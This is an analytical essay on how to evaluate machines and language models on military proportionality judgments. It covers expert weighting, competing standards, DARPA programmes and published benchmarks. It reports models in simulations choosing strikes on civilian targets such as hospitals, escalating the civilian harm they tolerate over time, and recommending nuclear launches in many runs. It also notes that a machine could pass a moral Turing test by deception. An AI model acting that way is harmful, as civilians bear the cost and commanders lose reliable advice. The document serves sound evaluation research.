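Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method for this. Each expert gives three figures for an uncertain quantity: one that the true value has a 5 percent chance of falling below, one with a 50 percent chance and one with a 95 percent chance. An analyst might give 2, 5 and 12 for the number of casualties in a strike. Some of the questions are calibration questions, whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn.

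Suppose the analyst does this for 20 past strikes. If she has judged her uncertainty well, the true number should exceed her highest figure about once and her middle figure about ten times. If it exceeds her highest figure eight times, she is far too confident and should get little weight. The method also rewards narrow ranges, because an analyst who always says "between 0 and 500" would rarely be wrong but would be no use to a commander. An analyst's score is her accuracy multiplied by the informativeness of her ranges.

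Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, reviewed 49 studies that used the method with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to political violence. Only 133 of the experts passed a standard statistical test of the accuracy of their ranges. The reviewers calculated weights from about 80 percent of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

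Cooke's group has an interest in its own method, but the comparison excluded the questions used to set the weights, and the gain was large. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports that central forecasts from performance-weighted panels missed by an average of 2.2 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for equally weighted panels. Even the better figure is a large error, so an army should not expect weighting to make its casualty estimates precise.

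In the same work, Cooke tested whether agreement among experts could replace a track record. Across 40 panels with 698 experts and more than 10,000 forecasts whose outcomes were known, agreement did not predict how well a panel performed, so it can't be used to identify a good panel. Experts who agreed more with their colleagues about where the true values could lie tended to be more accurate in panels that were accurate overall, and less accurate in inaccurate panels.

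Using this method for strikes would require reliable counts of the dead, which are scarce. If investigators missed half the deaths, the analysts who forecast too few casualties would get the best scores and the most influence. An army could start with the strikes whose sites investigators visited, although those may differ from strikes at sites investigators could not reach.

There are no such calibration questions for weighing deaths against advantage. The obvious cases, such as the refugee camp and the ammunition dump, could exclude someone who doesn't understand the rule. But nearly every competent officer would get them right, so they can't show whose limit is better in a hard case.

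Weighting panel members' value judgments by their forecasting accuracy would also be a mistake. Suppose the permissive officers were better at predicting casualties. Giving them more say over what counts as excessive would push the labels towards approval, although they had only shown that they could estimate how many people would die. It is better to have the best forecasters estimate the deaths, then ask the whole panel whether that number is excessive.

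### Models trained on experts' verdicts

Some researchers have already built models to reproduce experts' verdicts on proportionality. *Genetic Algorithms for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) uses a method loosely based on evolution. The computer starts with many candidate rules, each of which turns levels of injury, death, damage to objects and military advantage into a verdict of "proportional" or "disproportional". It keeps the rules that best match "expert-defined proportionality judgments", combines and randomly alters them, and repeats this over many generations. Maathuis reports high accuracy "within the deterministic rule sets".

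A deterministic rule set always gives the same verdict for the same combination of harm and advantage. High accuracy therefore shows that the computer found rules that match those verdicts, which is useful if an army has settled its policy and wants software to apply it consistently. It doesn't show that other experts would accept the policy, because any disagreement among them has to be resolved before the computer starts learning.

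A machine can score high and still often disagree with some of the officers. On the 100 strikes judged by seven permissive and three strict officers, a machine that always matched the majority label would be 100 percent accurate. It would agree with each permissive officer on all 100 strikes, but with each strict officer on only 60. If seven of the ten officers had been strict, the same machine would score 60 percent.

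Maathuis trained two models, one that counts psychological damage to civilians as part of the harm and one that doesn't, and both reached high accuracy. If a strike would kill nobody but leave a whole town traumatized, one model could classify it as proportionate and the other as disproportionate, and each could be correct by its own labels. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a commander should count the trauma.

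## Choosing the standard a machine should meet

Labels tell an evaluator how people answered, but someone still has to decide whose answers a machine should match, and how closely. Suppose a strike is likely to kill 12 civilians, and ten officers have the limits from the earlier example: 0, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 15, 20 and 50 deaths. The army could choose any of these seven standards (the last column assumes that the machine accepts the forecast of 12, and several of the limits are invented):

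| Standard | Limit for this strike | What the machine should do |
|---|---|---|
| The typical expert | 6.5, the median | Refuse |
| The best expert | 15, from the officer with the best record | Approve |
| A deliberating panel | 10, after a day of discussion | Refuse |
| The full spread of expert answers | Anything from 0 to 50 | Either |
| One named commander's values | 20 | Approve |
| The outer limit of the law | 30 | Either |
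| A stricter policy | 5 | Refuse |

A machine that refuses the strike meets five of the seven standards, and one that approves it meets four. A developer who picked the standard after seeing the results could pass either machine, so the army should choose the standard before the test.

### Better than soldiers

Human performance is an attractive standard if people perform badly. The roboticist Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that armed robots could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, and that this would save civilians even if the robots still made mistakes. In a guest post for IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that humanity has "a rather dismal record in ethical behavior in the battlefield". Robots could have better sensors and would not get angry or frustrated. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, he proposed that such weapons should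 have to outperform soldiers on noncombatant casualties before being accepted.

A standard based on civilian casualties is more practical than most because investigators can count casualties, at least roughly. But a machine can lower the count by refusing strikes. Suppose soldiers destroy 80 targets and kill 200 civilians, while a machine destroys 18 targets and kills 50. The machine killed far fewer civilians in total but more per target, about 2.8 compared with 2.5. A fair comparison requires the machine and the soldiers to achieve the same military results, and somebody has to judge whether their targets were equally valuable.

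Outperforming soldiers also doesn't make a machine's attacks lawful. If soldiers break the proportionality rule in ten strikes out of 100 and a machine breaks it in five, replacing the soldiers would be an improvement, but those five would still be illegal. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow says the case for letting machines choose targets in some restricted settings is stronger than critics admit. He still considers the practice unethical, for reasons that don't depend on how many people die. His objection has less force against decision-support systems, which leave the decision to a person.

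Some researchers have instead proposed a moral Turing test, which a machine passes if people who discuss right and wrong with it can't tell it from a human. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, reject this because a machine could pass by deception, or by reasoning as poorly as people sometimes do. They would rather verify how the machine decides, which requires a design that represents the machine's norms explicitly. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, add that such tests measure conversation, whereas morality is mainly about actions.

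Good conversation is also an easy standard to meet by now. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 US adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4, a language model from 2023, above those written by people, without knowing the source of each. A commander would learn little from such a result about how many civilian deaths the model would accept to destroy a radio mast.

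An inspector may be able to verify that a machine applies a limit of 8 deaths exactly as its designers wrote it, but the inspection can't show that 8 is the right limit.

### Winning by averaging

Evaluators often measure how close a machine's judgments come to those of experts, because nobody can count correct weighings. As the example of the three officers in the noise calculation shows, a machine that comes closer to the experts than they come to one another doesn't necessarily judge better than a typical expert, though evaluators may conclude that it does.

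Officer A's limits for the three strikes, measured in doublings, were 1, 0 and 2. B's were 1, 3 and 5, and C's were 4, 6 and 5. To score an officer, the researcher compares each of his limits with the average of the other two officers' limits. On strike 2, A's limit was 0 and the other two averaged 4.5, so the squared distance is 20.25. The average squared distance over all nine limits is 7.5.

A machine now answers every strike with the average of the three officers' answers, which is 2 for strike 1, 3 for strike 2 and 4 for strike 3. On strike 2, it differs from A's reference of 4.5 by 1.5, a squared distance of 2.25. Its average squared distance from the same nine references is 0.83, a ninth of the officers' score.

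The machine would have beaten the officers by the same factor whatever they had answered, even if they had answered at random. With three officers, the panel's average is always three times closer to the average of any two than the third officer's answer is, so the machine's squared error is one-ninth of the officer's. With ten officers, it would be one-hundredth.

The answers used to score the machine also went into its average, which could be seen as an unfair advantage. But a machine can beat the officers without using the files. One that outputs "8 deaths" (3 doublings) every time scores 1.5, beating the average officer by a factor of five, even though it allows as many deaths for a parked truck as for a headquarters.

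Keeping the scored answers secret makes the test fairer, but the machine keeps much of its advantage. If the officers are typical of a large corps, the average squared distance between two officers picked at random will be about 10. A machine that gives the corps average for each strike will have an average squared distance of about 5 from a randomly picked officer.

Averaging improves forecasts when people's mistakes partly cancel out, as the estate agents' did. But we can't say whether an average limit on civilian deaths is more correct than the individual limits, only that it is more typical.

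### Whether disagreement caps the machine's score

Many researchers have assumed that a machine can't agree with experts more than the experts agree with one another. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested this assumption in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. They simulated two annotators who sorted cases into two groups with some randomness, trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 of their answers, and tested it on 100 new cases. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35.

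Richie and colleagues then made one annotator more lenient than the other. The model's lead grew because the model learned a compromise between the two. It lost its lead in some of the simulations where it lacked a fact that the annotators used. Software could easily lack such facts if it can't access the intelligence that officers rely on.

So disagreement among officers doesn't limit a machine's score, but neither does a score above their level of agreement show that the machine judges better. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, found a way to make such scores more informative. They compared AI models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority answer of five other radiologists as the label. One task was to spot medical devices in the image. These are the results for Google's Gemini 3:

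| How the five labellers voted | X-rays | Radiologists matched the majority | Gemini 3 matched the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to two | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| Four to one | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| Unanimously | 345 | 98% | 72% |

The model looks almost as good as a radiologist on the disputed X-rays but is far worse on the ones that every labeller found clear. Testing only disputed cases would have hidden this, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. For strikes, that means first checking whether a machine refuses to bomb the refugee camp and allows the attack on the ammunition dump, because a machine that gets these clear cases wrong is incompetent, however well it does on the hard ones.

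They expect any person or machine to match the majority about 60 percent of the time when experts split 60 to 40. That is right for another expert drawn from the same group, but a machine can learn which answer most experts give and match the majority more often. Chance still limits its accuracy when the panel is small. If 60 percent of all officers would approve a strike, a panel of five will vote to approve it only 68 percent of the time, so a machine that always predicted the view of most officers would disagree with the panel in about a third of such cases.

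### One error in every strike

A perfectly consistent machine can be more dangerous than a noisy group of officers with the same mean squared error. Suppose an army's policy sets the limit at 8 deaths for a certain kind of target, but half of its officers apply a limit of 4 and the other half a limit of 16. Each officer's limit is one doubling above or below the policy, and these errors cancel out, so the group has no bias and a mean squared error of 1. A machine that always applies a limit of 16 has no noise but a bias of one doubling, so its mean squared error is also 1.

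Then 100 requests come in, each with 12 expected deaths, and whichever officer is on duty decides each one. The officers will probably approve between 40 and 60. The machine approves all 100, which means 1,200 expected deaths that the policy forbids, compared with roughly 600 under the officers. If the machine's limit had been 4, its mean squared error would have been the same, but it would have approved none of the requests.

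A second opinion is also less useful when it comes from a copy of the same machine. If two randomly chosen officers both had to approve each strike, about 25 of the 100 would go ahead, whereas a second copy of the machine would approve every strike the first one did.

Having the same model play several people may not help much either. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), three language models judged how similar stories were while playing a range of personas. The personas agreed with one another at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 and 0.73 within two of the models, and 0.49 within the third. Alpha was 0.42 across all 93 combinations of persona and model, and 0.33 among people who had judged the stories. Judging stories is very different from judging air strikes, and agreement isn't the same as shared error, but the results suggest that an army wanting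 independent opinions should at least use different models.

Officers' errors aren't independent either, because officers take the same courses, follow the same orders and may all use the same outdated census. But their errors are likely to be less alike than those of identical copies of a program.

Lower noise is still a gain if it doesn't come with too much extra bias. The three officers' judgments had a system variance of 3.33. If the officers had no bias as a group, a machine with no noise would have a lower mean squared error as long as its bias stayed below 1.83 doublings, a factor of about 3.5. For forecasts of deaths, an army can check the machine's bias against casualty counts. A steady error is also easy to correct. If strikes keep killing twice as many people as the machine predicts, the army can double the predictions.

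Nobody can compute the bias in a machine's proportionality judgments unless someone has fixed the correct limit on civilian harm. Even without that limit, consistency means that people in similar buildings get the same treatment whoever is on duty, but whether this is good for them depends on the treatment.

### The best officer and the panel

An army might prefer software that copies its best officer. For forecasts, it can find that person by checking years of predictions against the number of people who died. For the weighing, picking the officer whose answers lie closest to everyone else's would not work, because the result depends on who is on the panel. Among the three officers, B is closest, with an average squared distance of 1.5 compared with 10.5 for both A and C, but only because B happens to be in the middle. The machine that answers "8 deaths" every time scores exactly as well.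 If three more officers with A's limits joined the panel, A would rank first with a score of 1.7, ahead of B with 3.1, although nobody's judgment had improved.

A panel that discusses each strike is closer to real practice, since a commander usually hears from a lawyer and intelligence staff. Discussion can also help people notice that they misread the file. But a second panel might settle on a different limit, and the New York judges who had consulted colleagues for years still disagreed when they sentenced alone.

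The army can find out how much this matters by giving several panels the same files. The panels will almost certainly differ somewhat. Using the earlier estimate of 5.00 for the corps's system variance, a panel that only averaged three officers' limits in doublings would typically differ from the corps average by a factor of about 2.4. A panel of nine would reduce that to about 1.7, though a panel of either size may instead adopt the colonel's opinion.

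### The full spread of answers

An evaluator can accept any answer that falls within the experts' range instead of choosing one expert as the standard. DARPA, the US military's research agency, took this idea from medical imaging. Its *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers compare a program's outline with all the outlines that experts drew. If the program's outlines stay within the experts' distribution over many trials, the researchers call the program comparable to a human.

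This respects the discretion that the law seems to allow, and a machine doesn't lose points for siding with a reasonable minority. But a machine can stay inside the range on every strike and still be more permissive than any officer. Suppose one officer would accept 5 deaths for a bridge and 20 for a depot, while another would accept 20 for the bridge and 5 for the depot. A machine that accepts 20 for both never leaves the range, yet it would approve strikes that each officer would refuse. The evaluator should therefore also check whether the machine's average strictness falls within the range of the officers' averages. (Here it wouldn't.)

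Another problem is that the range can only grow as more people join the panel, and one officer with a limit of 50 can widen it a lot. Dropping the most extreme tenth of the limits at each end helps, but choosing a tenth instead of a quarter is also a value judgment.

### One person's values: In the Moment

DARPA's In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, studies whether a machine can decide as a particular person would. It deals with medical triage, the choice of whom to treat first, in cases where experienced people disagree. Matt Turek, who managed it, was interested in a specific kind of trust, which he defines in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm.

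The researchers first measure how strongly a person holds certain priorities. They then set an algorithm to match those priorities, compare its decisions with the person's and calculate an alignment score. In the original plan, triage professionals would read decisions made by a matched algorithm, an unmatched one and a human, without knowing which was which, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

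In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 military medical staff, most of them probably combat medics. The researchers measured four priorities: how much participants favour patients who were not to blame for the situation, how much they favour their own unit, how much they protect themselves, and whether they keep looking for more casualties or stay with the patients they have. Participants then rated decisions by algorithms that matched their priorities to different degrees.

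Participants trusted the better-matched algorithms more, but the link was weak. When several priorities were involved, the correlation was 0.23, so alignment accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between a matched algorithm and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time. Both options were machines, so this result doesn't show how often a medic would hand over a decision instead of making it.

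The programme has since moved on to cybersecurity, although its second phase was originally meant to cover mass-casualty triage. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by Kitware, one of the contractors, describes DARPA's aim as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60 to 85 percent. The 85 percent target is easy to confuse with the result from the forced choices.

This approach appeals for targeting because it makes clear who is responsible. If the machine applies General X's limits, General X can answer for them. But a person may well trust a machine because it shares their faults. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a triage case in which a thief has the more serious injuries. Before it is matched to a user, the system treats the thief first, but its choice can change if the user tells it to give "moral desert" a high priority. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent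 medical reasons may decide the order in which the wounded are treated, so a machine that copied some medics could break the law. A permissive commander might likewise approve of a permissive machine.

### The limit of the law and stricter policies

An army's attacks must be lawful, whatever else it wants from a machine. The outer limit of the law is therefore the least disputable of the seven standards, and it leaves commanders free to use their judgment within that limit. But outside the obvious cases, nobody knows where the limit lies. A machine that met only this standard could also approve every strike up to the limit, which few commanders would do.

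An army can choose a stricter limit as a matter of policy. Engineers can then test exactly whether the machine stays within it, and the army can change the number if it proves wrong. But a strict limit can also lead to civilian deaths if the machine refuses a strike that would have stopped a massacre. A government can also loosen the policy as easily as it can tighten it.

DARPA's ASIMOV programme tries to turn law, military doctrine and ethics into tests for autonomous weapons. Its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asked contractors for ways to score both how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready a weapon is to handle it. By the end of the second year, the contractors' tests had to cover 95 percent of their intended scenarios and give the same score at least 95 percent of the time when minor details changed.

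The New Republic reported that DARPA's budget request included $5 million for ASIMOV, with another $22 million to follow in 2025. When the agency named seven contractors in December 2024, the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said in the announcement, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible" (DARPA, 2024).

The most developed public result of DARPA's ASIMOV programme seems to be a test called REBAR. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) doesn't name ASIMOV, but DARPA funded the work, the ASIMOV contractor Kitware took part, and the test closely follows the programme's design. The test breaks five broad principles, such as "responsible" and "governable", into 135 things a computer can observe in a simulation.

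Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searched for targets such as a mobile radar. The drone recognized objects well and usually completed its mission. But even in easy scenarios, it often marked targets close to civilian bystanders when it should not have, a problem that a test of mission success alone would have missed. The researchers concluded that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be.

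The difficulty score is less convincing. In the worked example, which concerns recognizing vehicles, it depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. These factors can make vehicles harder to see without making it harder to decide how many deaths destroying a radar would justify. The score also equals the rating of the easiest factor, so a flight through thick fog gets the lowest difficulty score if it isn't raining.

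Failing a check can even raise the readiness score. In another of their examples, a system passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50 and scores 30, the lowest of these. On a second run it fails the easiest check, and its score rises to 50 because only passed checks count. A separate confidence figure drops from 100 to 66 percent, so a careful reader would notice, but anyone who quoted only the readiness score would report the failure as an improvement.

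Combining several ethical measures into one score creates another problem, because the choice of weights can decide which option ranks higher. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025), from the University of New South Wales, another ASIMOV contractor, ranks two invented scenarios for using an autonomous weapon. The first scores 15 for protecting its own side's forces and 4 for proportionality, and the second scores 8 and 10. If force protection gets 54 percent of the weight, with the rest going to proportionality, the first wins by 9.94 to 8.92. If force protection gets 7 percent, the second wins by 9.86 to 4.77. The ranking flips at about 46 percent.

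Akay and colleagues calculate the weights from how much each measure varies across simulations, so that nobody has to choose them each time. Casualties that are high in every scenario would therefore count for less. The figure of 7 percent came from a method that gives more weight to whichever measure differs more from what an expert expected. A measure can be surprising without being important, so a person still has to decide which measures matter.

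An army could define a case's difficulty more simply, by how evenly officers split on it. It would have to collect the officers' answers, which a simulation can't replace.

### A split standard

None of the seven standards suits every part of the judgment, so it makes sense to use different ones for different parts:

| Part of the judgment | What the machine must do | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
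| Predicting civilian harm | Forecast at least as well as trained analysts given the same files | Counts of the dead and injured |
| Giving coherent answers | Pass every dominance test, and change its answers less often than officers do when an irrelevant detail changes | Pairs of nearly identical cases |
| Weighing harm against advantage | Stay within the experts' range on each strike and in its average strictness | The panel's answers |
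| Applying the final limit | Never recommend a strike above it | A named authority who answers for the number |

Research on emergency medicine supports separating prediction from decision. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) found that capable models all ranked patients well by urgency. The unsafe behaviour of one deployed tool came largely from how it turned its rankings into decisions when nobody had specified its priorities. The paper recommends stating priorities and testing models under a range of them. For strikes, an evaluator could run the same machine with strict, moderate and permissive limits and check whether its recommendations change as they should.

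The parts may not be fully separable. For example, deciding whether to count voluntary human shields as civilians is partly a legal and moral choice, but it also changes the forecast. The army can settle such definitions in writing before the test. Military advantage is harder to deal with because investigators can rarely check it, so the table has no row for predicting it. Evaluators should use evidence of the advantage where it exists, such as how long a radio stayed silent. Otherwise, they should tell the machine what advantage to assume.

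A machine might also pass the test for each part and still fail as a whole. Suppose the limit is 8 deaths and the machine forecasts half the true number, which might still be as accurate as the analysts' forecasts. It predicts 7 deaths for a strike that will kill 14, and approves the strike because 7 is below the limit. The evaluator therefore needs a final test of the complete system, from the surveillance images to the recommendation. The machine should also have to pass each part's test separately. If the army averaged the scores, a machine that accepts more deaths when the target is worth less could still pass because its forecasts were excellent.

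The experts' range depends on who is on the panel. Officers from a permissive army will produce a permissive range, and a machine that is just as permissive will pass. Publishing a separate range for each group on the panel would show how the groups differ, but it wouldn't settle which group is right.

The most serious objection is that the authority may set the limit too high, or that a fixed limit, like the Pentagon's abandoned cut-off values, may not fit every situation. Even if the limit is wrong, naming the authority lets a parliament, a court or a successor know whom to question and what to change, which is impossible if the limit is hidden in a machine's training data. A commander should also remain free to refuse a strike below the limit, because otherwise every such strike would be treated as permitted.

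### Reporting the human side of the comparison

The standard compares the machine with people in three of its four parts, so readers need to know who those people were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology that bear on weapons, has a checklist for describing human baselines. Under it, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also give the human results, describe the conditions, including what resources people could use, and list any differences from the test the machine took. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference.

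Companies don't follow such rules consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on three leading AI models from spring 2025 against the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, though often inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

Reports on judgments of strikes would need more than this checklist. Besides the number of officers, they should give the officers' countries, experience and political leanings, since these may all shift the answers. A single average would hide the disagreement, so the evaluator should publish the spread, separate results for easy and hard cases, and how often officers contradicted themselves when they saw a case again. Anyone who compares a machine with "the average officer" should also give the score of a machine that always outputs "8 deaths".

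Differences in test conditions can decide the result. If officers had five minutes and a two-page summary, while the machine had the full intelligence file and its developers kept the best of ten attempts, the machine might win only because it had more information and more chances. A fair test would give both sides the same file and one attempt. The army may also want to know how officers do with the machine's help, since that is how it would use a decision-support system. It would have to test that combination separately.

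## How language models have been tested on such judgments

There seems to be no published test in which a language model and a panel of officers judge the same strikes, with the expected deaths and military advantage stated for each. Researchers have tested models on related tasks, such as refusing to help with war crimes, choosing targets in a simulated war and deciding a war crimes appeal. People did the same task in only a few of these tests, and most of the models have since been replaced by newer ones.

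### Requests that are plainly unlawful

Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave 322 unlawful requests to eight models from late 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The requests violated the 161 rules of customary law listed by the International Committee of the Red Cross. One was for instructions on forcing medical or religious staff to fight on the front lines. Three language models classified each answer as a refusal or not by majority vote. The study counted refusals as correct and did not test any people.

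The models refused from 88.8 percent (Mistral Large) to 100 percent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the requests. They differed much more in how often they gave a reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused with an explanation 80 percent of the time, and OpenAI's o3-mini only 8 percent. When the researchers added a general instruction about the law, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of refusing with an explanation rose from 25 to 98 percent. Because one instruction can so strongly affect whether a model gives an explanation, the explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached its decision.

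Mavi and colleagues chose unambiguous violations, similar to the case of the refugee camp that nobody may bomb, so their test provides little evidence about close cases. If one model would accept 3 civilian deaths to silence a military radio and another would accept 50, both could still score 100 percent by declining to help terrorise civilians. A model that refused every question about war could also score 100 percent, so a test of proportionality has to include lawful strikes that a model should not reject.

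### Choosing targets in a simulated war

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, let models choose their own targets. In each simulation, a single model controlled six invented countries in an air war. On each of 14 turns, it picked three actions per country from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to 15 kinds of air strike. Drinkall ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all since superseded, and set the war in three different regions.

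| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | About two thirds | About a third | About a sixth |
| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |

Drinkall counted a strike on a purely civilian target, such as a hospital, as a violation. Everything else had no correct answer, and Drinkall only compared the models with one another. The region made little difference.

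No people played, and Drinkall acknowledges that the results include no baseline for acceptable behaviour. As a rough baseline, picking actions at random would have produced about 42 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, because the six countries took up to 252 actions (6 × 14 × 3) and five of the 30 options were such strikes. The models chose far fewer, but even one deliberate attack on a hospital is a serious crime. Drinkall notes that the list of actions may also have encouraged violence, because half the options were strikes.

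Strikes on civilian targets break the separate rule against attacking civilians, so they aren't evidence about proportionality. Drinkall's measure of tolerated harm comes closer to testing it. Each type of civilian or dual-use target had a fixed number of expected deaths, such as 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital, averaged from three real incidents. The strikes the models chose averaged 16.5 expected deaths in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five. A model that seems restrained at the start of a crisis may therefore not stay restrained, and a test with one question per case would not detect the change.

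The average can mislead, though. A model that bombs one railway station scores 30. If it also bombs five bridges, its score drops to about 9, although the expected deaths rise from 30 to 55. The simulation also has no figure for strikes on purely military targets, such as an airbase, so it can't show how many civilians a model would accept killing around one, although these are the most ordinary cases for the proportionality rule.

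### A checklist in place of an answer key

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model had to propose a plan. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, which three other language models used to mark the plans. For proportionality, the marking models used the checklist to compare the expected military advantage with the expected civilian harm, based on earlier cases.

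Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 percent of the situations that tested it, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0 percent. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31 to 39 percent. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 percent of the total. Compressing the small models to save memory made them much worse, and one fell from 31.0 to 7.5 percent. A full model's score therefore doesn't apply to a compressed copy on a soldier's laptop.

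On a sample of 27 scenarios, language models that marked with the checklists agreed with human experts 89 percent of the time on average, compared with 71 percent for models that judged freely. But a checklist can only be used to decide a close case if somebody has already settled how much harm is too much. The 2020 experiment with academics and officers found that experts don't agree on that, so three other lawyers might well have written a stricter or looser list. Claude's plans satisfied this particular list 92.0 percent of the time, but Li and colleagues don't report how officers would have scored on it.

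There are two further reasons for caution. The three models that marked the plans were also among the nine tested, so each helped to mark its own plans. The scores also leave out any scenario that a model refused to discuss, and GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent of the scenarios. The three commercial models refused every scenario based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was comparable. A model that an army relied on might therefore answer in one war and refuse in another.

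The result on conflicting intelligence may matter most for forecasting harm. Replacing 40 percent of the tactical facts with contradictory reports lowered the score for the quality of Claude's plans from 0.84 to 0.48. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other, when a careful analyst would have said that the number of people in the building was uncertain.

### Comparisons with judges and security experts

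The closest comparison between a model and people on a legal question uses the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn gave to US federal judges. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the same case, again varying the precedent and how likeable the general was. Because the case had no correct verdict, they looked at how each factor affected the decision. The precedent had a strong effect on GPT-4o and the general's likeability had no effect, while the opposite was true of the judges.

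In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) then tried to make the model decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it explicitly to take sympathy into account. Its answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant. An army that tries to match a model to one commander's values by describing them in a prompt should check that the description changes the model's decisions.

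The human evidence in this comparison is weaker than it looks, because the general's likeability had much less effect, if any, when researchers pooled judges from seven countries. GPT-4o may therefore have failed to reproduce an effect that most judges don't show either.

In a second experiment, judges and models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The models were fully consistent and made no mistakes, while the judges disagreed and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. Posner suspects that the models' consistency is partly a weakness, because law students also apply rules rigidly and nobody wants them as judges. Mistakes could be counted in this experiment because the rules pointed to an answer. Without such rules, as with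 a strike that would kill 12 people to silence a radio, perfect consistency shows only that the model has a stable limit.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, GPT, Gemini and Claude also varied much less than 123 retired judges when sentencing two fictional offenders. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, which favours any machine that gives a middling answer every time. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports that GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied less than human jurors in sexual assault cases and were slower to convict, but showed the same psychological biases.

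The largest comparison of language models with military and security experts tested decisions in a crisis rather than judgments about a strike. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 experts played a wargame in 48 teams. Chinese militia boats surround a US carrier group near Taiwan, and each team advises the president, choosing from 21 possible actions over two moves. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now obsolete, played the same game by writing out a discussion among six imaginary advisers and then choosing for the team.

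The game had no best move, so the researchers compared how often people and models chose each action. GPT-3.5 showed no clear difference from the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. GPT-3.5 was the weakest model but resembled the experts most, so a more capable model won't necessarily behave more like them. Equal frequencies are weak evidence of agreement, because the experts and a model could each fire in half of the games, but the experts only when China escalates and the model only when it doesn't.

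The simulated advisers were a poor substitute for real ones. Their discussions maintained what Lamparth and colleagues call "a farcical harmony", and describing the advisers in the prompt as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that wargames played by language models provide data about the models, not about human behaviour.

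### Asking a model the same thing again

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) used nearly the same crisis but let five models, the newest from mid-2024, answer in their own words. They collected 20 answers at a time and scored how much each pair differed, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In a trial on other texts, replacing words with synonyms gave a score of 0.08 and changing the meaning gave 0.37. All five models' answers differed by more than wording could explain. For most models, rephrasing the question without changing its meaning could make the answers vary more than repeating it word for word.

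This score compares whole texts, so two plans that both hold fire may count as different because one adds sanctions. Counting decisions is clearer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in a board game. The opponent could not retaliate, launching always won the game, and the prompt never mentioned civilians. Touchent ran each version 30 times in each of four languages.

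In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs even though its side was already winning. At that rate, two runs of the same prompt reach opposite decisions 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). In Japanese it never launched. When Touchent added an instruction to write all analysis in English, the launch rate for the English prompt rose from 40 to 93 percent. A multinational headquarters could therefore get different advice depending on the language its staff work in, and testing the software only in English would not reveal this.

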